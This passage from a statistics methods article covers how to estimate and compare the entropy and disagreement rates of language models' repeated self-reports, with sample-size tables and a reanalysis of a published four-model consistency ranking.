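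Blackwell and colleagues suggest a more formal rule for benchmark scores: add repeats until the interval around the mean score is narrow enough. Most of their tests reached a width of 0.01 within 30 repeats, and four repeats were usually enough on a benchmark of 5,760 questions. Their interval uses the standard deviation between repeats, which works when each repeat averages many questions. With a single yes/no question, the rule could end sampling almost immediately, because identical answers have a standard deviation of zero. A model that gives the minority answer 10% of the time will start with three identical answers 73% of the time. For researchers who want to use this kind of rule on one question, the Wilson interval at least avoids this problem, because its width stays above zero even when all the answers match.

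When a question has more than two options, entropy depends on more than one share, so an interval for a single share can't be converted into an interval for entropy. Bayesian intervals are the most practical choice here for small samples, and they also work when all the sampled answers are the same.

### Why the simple bootstrap fails

Many researchers would use the bootstrap here, since it works for almost any statistic and needs no formula. In the percentile bootstrap, the researcher draws ten answers with replacement from the ten observed, calculates their entropy, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these entropies are the ends of the interval.

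When every answer in a sample is the same, every bootstrap resample is unanimous too, so the bootstrap interval for entropy runs from zero to zero. If a model gives a minority answer 10% of the time, about 35% of ten-answer samples will be unanimous, and the interval will miss the true entropy at least that often.

The bootstrap also repeats the bias. Resamples of nine "yes" answers and one "no" have an average entropy of 0.385 bits, below the sample's own 0.469. The sample's entropy already tends to be too low, so the interval should shift upward, but the bootstrap shifts it downward.

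Palma and colleagues tested the percentile bootstrap by drawing 1,000 samples from each of several artificial animal communities. With four species and ten animals per sample, its 95% intervals contained the true entropy 36%, 62% and 54% of the time, depending on how evenly the species were distributed. With twenty fairly even species, also with ten animals per sample, the intervals never contained the true entropy, because it was 2.70 nats (3.90 bits) and a sample of ten animals cannot give more than 2.30 nats (3.32 bits). The same could happen with free-text self-reports that fall into many groups by meaning.

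They recommend the bootstrap-t, which divides each resample's deviation by its own standard error. Its coverage in the three communities of four species was 99%, 86% and 88%. I would not rely on the 99% figure.

In that community, a single species made up 96% of the animals, so about 64% of the samples contained only that species. The bootstrap-t divides by the standard error, which is zero for such a sample, so the 99% figure probably excludes those cases. The intervals were also very wide, averaging 1.08 nats (1.56 bits), when the largest possible entropy was 1.39 nats (2 bits).

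### Telling two models apart

Suppose one model says "no" 10% of the time and another 20%, so that their true entropies are 0.469 and 0.722 bits. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the study) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The usual formula for the number of samples from each model is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / (H₁ − H₂)²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a difference must exceed to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of studies exceed it. Each v is the variance of one answer's surprise, from the formula for the standard error without the division by N:

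- for a 10% minority, 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.17² = 0.904
- for a 20% minority, 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.640

The difference in entropy is 0.253 bits, so N is 7.85 × 1.544 / 0.0640, or about 190 samples per model.

On a yes/no question, the researcher could also compare the shares of "no" directly. If both models usually give the same answer, the one with the larger minority share also has the higher entropy, so the two comparisons come to the same thing. Fisher's exact test is the standard method for small counts. It takes the total number of "no" answers as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly between the models. It is somewhat cautious, so it needs more samples:

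| Minority shares | Entropies (bits) | Difference (bits) | Samples per model for 80% power, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0.469 and 1.000 | 0.531 | about 25 |
| 10% and 30% | 0.469 and 0.881 | 0.412 | about 72 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.469 and 0.722 | 0.253 | about 219 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.971 and 1.000 | 0.029 | about 408 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.286 and 0.469 | 0.183 | about 474 |

Ten samples per model are too few to reliably detect even the largest of these differences, because the power is only about 30%. *The Dice Roll Method* also reports low power for counts of recommended brands. Ten samples gave a power of 43% to 63% for a large effect, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 samples.

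A large difference in entropy between two models can therefore be due to chance when each model is sampled only ten times. Suppose one model gives ten "yes" answers, and another gives six "yes" and four "no". Their plug-in entropies are 0 and 0.97 bits, where the maximum is 1 bit. If the models had the same answer distribution, the chance that all four "no" answers would come from the second model is 210/4,845, or 4.3%. All four were equally likely to come from the first, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for concluding that the models answer differently.

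Bowyer and colleagues regard Fisher's test as too conservative for small samples, and this result is close enough to the threshold for that to matter. An exact test that doesn't fix the total number of "no" answers gives a p-value of 0.042. Researchers should choose the test before they see the answers. When two reasonable tests give p-values on opposite sides of the threshold, it is sensible to collect more samples.

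### Different answers and different entropies

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more common, so a model that says "yes" nine times out of ten has the same entropy as one that says "no" nine times out of ten. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.001 for these two models, which is strong evidence that their answers differ but no evidence that one is more variable than the other. Some common tests, including Fisher's, don't test whether entropies differ, so a paper that compares entropies needs one that does.

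A permutation test shuffles the answers between the two models, or between wordings. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with an entropy difference at least as large as the real one. This handles the bias well, because the shuffled groups are as small as the real ones. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how similarly ten European languages assign grammatical gender. The choice of entropy estimator changed the size of the associations, but a test with 1,000 permutations found the same pairs of languages significant with each estimator.

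Shuffling is justified only if both sets of answers come from the same distribution, which is the hypothesis being tested. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that if the hypothesis is only that, say, the medians are equal, the test can have the wrong error rate however large the samples are. This is because the shuffled data behave like draws from a mixture of the two distributions, and the statistic may vary much more or less in the mixture than in the real samples.

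This problem is severe for entropy. Suppose one model says "no" 10% of the time, another says "yes" 10% of the time, and each is sampled ten times. Their true entropies are identical. The pooled answers are about half "yes" and half "no", so nearly every shuffled group has an entropy close to 1 bit, and the differences between shuffled groups are tiny. Ordinary sampling variation in the real data is large by comparison, so a permutation test on the entropy difference rejects at the 5% level in 65% of such studies. The distributions do differ, but a researcher who reported a difference in entropy would be wrong.

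To fix this, Chung and Romano divide the difference by its estimated standard error before shuffling. Fogarty (2021), in *Prepivoted permutation tests*, proposes a more general version that uses a large-sample p-value for the hypothesis of interest as the test statistic. Both tests are exact when the distributions are identical and approximately valid in large samples when only the parameters are equal. But the standard error must be above zero, which rules out unanimous samples, and the theory also has problems when the pooled answers are evenly split, as in the example above.

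Kermit Hutcheson's test, from *A test for comparing diversities based on the shannon formula* (1970), does address the hypothesis that two entropies are equal. It divides the difference by its standard error,

t = (H₁ − H₂) / √(V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates. It then compares t with a t distribution with (V₁ + V₂)² / (V₁²/N₁ + V₂²/N₂) degrees of freedom. Ramirez Delgado and Salinas, in *Hutcheson's t-test for two diversity indices*, provide code for it in R, using the variance formula without the small-sample term. Barradas (2020), in *How to run Hutcheson t-test on R?*, noticed that the original paper's variance has one more term than a version in circulation, so two programs can give slightly different results.

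Hutcheson's test uses this standard error, so it has the same faults. When one sample has ten "yes" answers and the other has six "yes" and four "no", the estimated variance is zero for the first and very small for the second. The test then gives t = 10.7 with ten degrees of freedom and a p-value below one in a million, whereas Fisher's test gave 0.087. When both models have a true minority share of 10%, Hutcheson's test with ten samples each gives a significant result 18% of the time instead of 5%. Adding the small-sample term doesn't change that figure.

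The three tests can disagree completely on the same counts:

| Results ("yes"–"no") | Difference in entropy (bits) | Fisher's test | Permutation test on entropy | Hutcheson's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 and 6–4 | 0.971 | 0.087 | 0.087 | below 0.000001 |
| 9–1 and 1–9 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10–0 and 1–9 | 0.469 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the first two tests detect that the models give opposite answers, which is obvious from the counts. But the entropies of 0 and 0.469 bits could easily come from two equally variable models.

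Hutcheson's test and a permutation test are not interchangeable for small sets of self-reports, although *Diversity t test* (2020), from the documentation of the statistics program PAST, presents the first as an alternative to the second. Fisher's test on the raw counts is a sound way to test whether two models answer a yes/no question differently. To compare the models' entropies, an interval for each is safer than any of these tests until both samples contain a fair number of minority answers.

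### Sample sizes by purpose

Thirty samples seem a reasonable minimum for a yes/no self-report that a paper discusses on its own, and a hundred would be much better. Samples of this size are often feasible. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used ten samples for each combination of 30 questions and 100 personas, or 30,000 requests per model. That design suits a study of averages across personas, but the same number of requests would provide 300 samples for each of 100 questions.

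The figures below assume independent samples, 95% confidence for limits and margins, and 80% power at the 5% level for comparisons.

| Purpose | Samples per model |
|---|---|
| Leading term of the bias under 0.05 bits | 15 for yes/no, 58 for five options, 87 for seven |
| Bias under 0.05 bits for any answer distribution | 29 for yes/no, 114 for five options, 171 for seven |
| Limit a minority answer to 10% after a unanimous result | 29 |
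| Limit a minority answer to 1% after a unanimous result | 299 |
| Yes/no entropy within about 0.2 bits | 90 |
| Yes/no entropy within about 0.1 bits | 350 |
| Tell a 10% minority from an even split | 25 |
| Tell a 10% minority from a 20% minority | 190 by the entropy formula, 219 with Fisher's test |

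## Comparing models over a whole questionnaire

Suppose a model gives the minority answer 10% of the time on each of a hundred yes/no questions, and a researcher draws five samples per question. The true average entropy is 0.469 bits. The plug-in estimates average 0.316 bits, and averaging over a hundred questions reduces the standard error to 0.038. A typical 95% interval therefore runs from 0.24 to 0.39 bits and excludes the true value.

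Adding questions makes the interval less likely to be right:

| Questions, with five samples each | Standard error of the average (bits) | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.122 | 76% |
| 25 | 0.077 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.038 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.019 | practically none |

Averaging over more questions largely cancels random errors, but the bias stays at 0.153 bits. Grassberger's *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* describes the same effect within a single distribution that has very many categories. The estimate in effect averages over the categories, so the statistical error disappears but the bias remains.

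Averaging also changes which estimator is best, because it reduces noise but not bias. On one question with ten samples and a 10% minority, the typical error is 0.19 bits for the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior and 0.35 bits for the jackknife. Over a hundred such questions, the Bayesian error only falls to 0.10 bits, because most of it is bias. The jackknife is noisier but has little bias, so its error falls to about 0.035 bits. The plug-in estimate's error is 0.09 bits.

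### When the bias cancels

Researchers usually care more about the difference between two models' entropies than about either entropy alone. The bias mostly cancels in that difference if both models have the same number of samples per question, the same number of answer options, and similar answer distributions, but any of these conditions can fail.

Comparisons are most misleading when sample sizes differ. Suppose two identical models both give a minority answer 10% of the time on each of 400 questions, and a researcher samples one model five times per question and the other ten times. Their average entropy estimates will be about 0.316 and 0.385 bits. The difference of 0.069 bits is 2.8 standard errors, so about 80% of such studies would report a significant difference between the identical models. Scherrer and colleagues' five-against-ten design has this problem when they compare their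 two sets of scenarios. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes a similar problem in measuring how much a nerve signal reveals about a stimulus.

Two models can use different numbers of options on the same questionnaire. If one sometimes refuses and the other never does, the first uses three options and the second two. With five samples, the leading term of the bias is then 0.29 bits for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the comparison understates the extra variety that the refusals add.

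Differences in the distributions are harder to notice, and they can reverse a ranking even when N and K are equal. Suppose one model splits evenly on 10 of 100 questions and is certain on the other 90, while a second gives the minority answer 2% of the time on every question. The second has the higher average entropy, but small samples put it lower:

| Average entropy (bits) | True | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
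|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split on 10 questions, certain on 90 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| 2% minority on all 100 | 0.141 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.107 |

Five samples nearly always include both answers when the split is even, but they miss a 2% minority answer about nine times out of ten. As a result, the entropy estimate is too low by a sixth for the first model and by half for the second. Adding more questions would not correct the order of the two models.

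### Making unequal samples comparable

The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of samples per question from every model. If the data already exist and the numbers differ, the researcher can reduce the larger set to match the smaller. Discarding answers at random wastes information, so averaging the entropy over all possible subsamples of the smaller size is better. For nine "yes" answers and one "no", half of the subsamples of five contain the "no" and have an entropy of 0.722 bits. The other half contain only "yes" answers and have zero entropy, so the average is 0.361 bits. The researcher can compare this average with the entropy of another model's five answers.

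Ecologists use this technique, called rarefaction, to compare habitats from which they have collected different numbers of animals. *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* lists rarefied species counts as unbiased. The rarefied entropy of a self-report is also unbiased, but only as an estimate of the average entropy that a study with five samples would find, which is still below the true entropy. Subsampling gives two models with the same answer distribution the same bias, but doesn't remove it.

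The same correction can also be applied to both models, using each model's own N. This works well when both answers are reasonably common. On near-unanimous questions, the Miller–Madow correction either does nothing or, if it counts the options offered, adds more to the entropy estimate of the model with fewer samples. Subsampling is therefore safer for a questionnaire with mostly near-unanimous answers.

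### The disagreement rate

Researchers can take subsampling down to two answers. Two matching answers have an entropy of zero and two different answers have an entropy of 1 bit, so the average over all pairs is simply the share of pairs that differ. This share estimates the disagreement rate, the probability that two independent samples give different answers:

D = 1 − Σ p_k²

If n_k of the N samples fall on option k, the estimate from pairs is

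D̂ = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Nine "yes" answers and one "no" make 45 pairs, of which nine differ, so the estimated disagreement rate is 20%. A model that gives the minority answer 10% of the time has a true disagreement rate of 18%. The probability that any two samples differ equals the true rate, so the estimate is right on average for any answer distribution and any N from 2 up. Grassberger shows that unbiased estimates of this kind exist for sums of squares, cubes and higher whole-number powers of the probabilities, though none exists for Shannon entropy.

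The formula doesn't pair any answer with itself. Putting the observed shares into 1 − Σ p_k² includes those pairs, which always agree. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) calculates that this makes the agreement rate too high by (1 − C)/N on average, where C is the true agreement rate. The disagreement rate is therefore too low on average, by a fifth with five samples and by half with two. Multiplying it by N/(N − 1) removes this bias exactly. Taking minus the logarithm of the corrected agreement rate gives a relative of Shannon entropy, but that estimate is too high on average because the logarithm is curved. Researchers should therefore average the corrected rates over the questionnaire, not their logarithms.

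The table shows a hundred questions on which the model has a 10% minority.

| Samples per question | Average plug-in entropy (true value 0.469 bits) | Average disagreement rate (true value 18%) | Standard error of the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.180 | 18% | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 0.316 | 18% | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 0.385 | 18% | 1.5 points |

Unlike the entropy column, the disagreement column doesn't change with the number of samples per question. Disagreement can therefore be compared directly between models with different numbers of samples, although the model with fewer samples has the larger random error. On a single question, the estimate is still crude. With two samples it can only be 0% or 100%, and ten identical answers still give 0%.

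The disagreement rate is, however, less sensitive to rare answers than entropy is, because squaring a small probability makes it negligible. Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% of the time. If the remaining 10% goes to one alternative, the disagreement rate is 18% and entropy is 0.469 bits. If it is spread evenly over four, the disagreement rate rises only to 18.75%, while entropy rises to 0.669 bits. *Looking for Rhizobacterial Ecological Indicators in Agricultural Soils* found the same tradeoff in DNA samples of soil bacteria. The Simpson index, which is built from the same sum of squares, reached 99% of its final value after about 153 sequences on average but hardly responded to rare groups, whereas Shannon entropy needed far larger samples to settle.

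The two measures can also rank models differently without either being wrong. In the earlier example, the model that splits evenly on ten questions has a higher average disagreement rate (5.0%) than the model with a 2% minority on every question (3.9%), but its average entropy is lower. The disagreement rate suits a researcher who wants to know how often a user would get a different answer on asking again. Entropy is better for finding models that have many rare alternative answers, if the samples are large enough to include them.

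Refusals can still be separated out. The total disagreement rate is the rate at which one sample in a pair refuses and the other answers, plus the disagreement rate among answers multiplied by the square of the answer rate. The answer rate is squared because the second term only counts pairs in which both samples are answers.

### Comparing question by question

Some questions draw varied answers from almost every model and others from almost none. If two models answer the same questionnaire, this variation between questions affects both, and a comparison can remove much of it. The researcher calculates the difference between the models' disagreement rates on each question, averages these differences, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average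 difference over Q questions as

(Var_A + Var_B − 2 Cov_AB) / Q

where Var_A and Var_B are the variances of the two models' scores across questions, and Cov_AB is their covariance. If the variances are equal and the scores correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, which seems to be a slip.) With few samples per question the correlation will usually be lower, because sampling noise is independent between models, and pairing then helps less.

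Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that pairing and averaging repeated answers make smaller differences between models detectable. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that the noise from generating different answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, at least in paired comparisons. These figures are for accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to any score averaged over questions.

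A bootstrap should follow the same structure by drawing whole questions with replacement, keeping all of both models' answers to each, and recalculating the average difference. Drawing from the pooled answers would treat five answers to one question as answers to five different questions, and redrawing answers within a question would bias the entropies downward a second time. Resampling whole questions avoids both problems but doesn't remove the bias already in the entropy estimates.

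Questionnaires often contain several versions of one item, such as paraphrases or reverse-worded statements, and these aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about a model's willingness to expand its own resources, with six paraphrases of each. The analysis pairs the answers paraphrase by paraphrase but resamples the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases. Ignoring such groups can make the standard error too small. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

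Kaplan also compares each model with itself. Every version of a model answered everything twice, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. This null test is easy to repeat for self-reports, but two samples of equal size from the same model have the same bias, so the test can find no difference even when both entropy estimates are far too low. If the real comparison uses unequal sample sizes, the null test needs the same unequal sizes to detect the problem they cause.

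This analysis treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, such as everything one might ask a model about its experiences. Wang notes that if a researcher cares only about the exact questions asked, only the noise in the answers counts, and the error bars can be narrower. Most claims about self-reports, however, extend beyond the exact questions asked.

### A ranking of four models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, needed to know four models' positions before making them debate. They collected 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. They then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model was inconsistent,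 which left 145.

They repeated each question six times, sorted the answers into two stances and a refusal category, and averaged the plug-in entropy over the questions to measure consistency. They describe Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most consistent, with GPT-4o close behind and o3 more variable. The design meets the equal-sample-size rule, and K is the same for all four models, but the comparison is weak because few answers varied.

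Six answers can produce only a few entropy values. A 5–1 split gives 0.4506 nats (0.650 bits), a 4–2 split 0.6365 nats (0.918 bits) and a 3–2–1 split 1.0114 nats (1.459 bits). The paper reports each model's mean and its highest single value, so the splits can be reconstructed. The last three columns below were derived this way, on the assumption that the means cover the 145 retained scenarios. The paper does not publish these figures.

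| Model | Mean entropy, nats (bits) | Highest value (nats) | Scenarios with any dissent | Dissenting answers out of 870 | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0106 (0.015) | 0.6365 | 3: one 4–2, two 5–1 | 4 | 0.83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0119 (0.017) | 0.6365 | 3: two 4–2, one 5–1 | 5 | 0.97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0124 (0.018) | 0.4506 | 4: all 5–1 | 4 | 0.92% |
| o3 | 0.0207 (0.030) | 1.0114 | 5: one 3–2–1, one 4–2, three 5–1 | 8 | 1.56% |

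For each model, only one combination of splits gives the published mean after rounding. The assumption about the 145 scenarios also seems correct, because no combination over all 300 scenarios gives the means for GPT-4o or Gemini. The paper's main text mentions five runs instead of six, but five answers cannot produce an entropy of 0.4506 nats.

The ranking therefore depends on three to five scenarios per model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each gave four dissenting answers, and Claude ranks higher only because two of its four fell on the same scenario. Ranking the models by disagreement rate instead swaps GPT-4o and Gemini.

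Even the largest gap, between Claude and o3, could easily be due to chance. A sign test uses only the scenarios on which one model varied and the other didn't, and its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. If the two models varied on entirely different scenarios, the split is five to three and the p-value is 0.73. If the three scenarios on which Claude varied are all among o3's five, the split is two to zero and the p-value is 0.50. A permutation test that swaps the two models' entropies within scenarios also uses the size of each difference, but its p-value can't be below 0.125, whatever the overlap.

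The bias also makes the true mean entropy uncertain, because six repeats can't distinguish between two explanations of GPT-4o's four dissents. They could come from a few scenarios on which its answers often vary, in which case its true mean could be close to the measured 0.0124 nats. Or GPT-4o could dissent about 0.46% of the time on every scenario, in which case a true mean of 0.029 nats (0.042 bits) would produce the same measured mean on average.

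The filter also limits the result, because Carro and colleagues kept a scenario only if every model was stable under paraphrase. This removed more than half of the original questions, probably including many on which repeated answers would also have varied. The results support the claim they needed, that the models' stances on the remaining 145 scenarios were steady enough to serve as a baseline for the debates, but they don't support ranking the four models.

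Testing every pair among four models also means six tests, each of which could produce a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, runs every pairwise comparison and offers two corrections. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. The 106 models in the study by Zhang and colleagues make 5,565 pairs, and uncorrected tests would flag about 278 of them even if all the models were equally variable. The same problem arises when a researcher tests one pair of models on each question separately.

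### Dividing 1,000 answers

Suppose a researcher can collect 1,000 answers per model. The best way to divide them between questions and repeats depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the models' overall variability or find out how a model answers particular questions.

#### Comparing overall variability

When new questions are available, Miller's formula shows that adding them improves the precision of an average score, such as accuracy, more than repeating old ones, because a new question reduces both sources of noise and a repeat reduces only one. A measure of spread, however, needs at least two samples per question. The table is calculated for a hypothetical model that always gives the same answer on half of the questions and gives a minority answer 10% of the time on the other half. Its true averages are a 9% disagreement rate and 0.235 bits of entropy.

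| Questions × samples | Standard error of the disagreement rate (points) | Bias of the plug-in entropy (bits) | Total error of the plug-in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 2 | 1.3 | −0.145 | 0.145 |
| 333 × 3 | 1.2 | −0.111 | 0.112 |
| 200 × 5 | 1.3 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
| 100 × 10 | 1.4 | −0.042 | 0.051 |
| 50 × 20 | 1.7 | −0.021 | 0.043 |
| 20 × 50 | 2.3 | −0.007 | 0.056 |
| 10 × 100 | 3.0 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

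For the disagreement rate, two to five samples per question work about equally well. Five is probably the best choice, because good questions are harder to write than answers are to collect. With 200 questions and five samples each, a difference of about 5 percentage points between two models has an 80% chance of being detected, and a smaller difference is enough if pairing helps. Estimating one model's average plug-in entropy takes about twenty samples per question. With fewer, most of the error is bias, and with more, the same total number of answers covers too few questions. A comparison between two models needs fewer samples per question only if their distributions are similar, because some of the bias then cancels.

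Studies of human ratings have also found that the best way to split a fixed budget between more items and more responses per item depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two AI models against a pool of human raters, and found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that on two datasets, measures sensitive to the whole distribution of responses reached significance with 1,000 responses in total, but only with 40 to 100 per item. Neither study measured self-reports, so these numbers may not apply to them.

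#### Describing particular questions

Samples of other questions help very little in estimating how steadily a model answers one question, such as a question about distress. The same 1,000 answers could cover ten questions with 100 samples each, or 33 questions with 30 each. If all the answers to a question agreed, the upper limit on the minority share would be 3% in the first design and 9.5% in the second. With five samples per question, the limit would be 45%, so the design that is best for comparing averages gives almost no information about any one question.

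All the samples for a question should go into a single estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of using 128 responses to decide whether a training problem was too hard for a model. One calculated a single pass rate from all 128, and the other split them into four blocks of 32 and flagged the problem only if it was flagged in every block. The single pass rate gave more reproducible labels. A researcher who runs four small studies of a question and requires them to agree is likely to lose precision in the same way.

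Researchers often don't know in advance which questions to concentrate on. One compromise is to ask a hundred questions five times each and use the other 500 answers on those that show any dissent. The first stage finds evenly split questions 94% of the time and questions with a 30% minority 83% of the time, but it finds a 10% minority only 41% of the time, so a question that gets five identical answers may still vary. The final estimates should use only the second-stage answers, because including the answers that led to a question's selection would exaggerate how variable it is. Kaplan followed a similar rule after a preliminary run had pointed to two kinds of behaviour, and wrote new questions for both. One model's rate of declining extra resources fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 points on the new questions.
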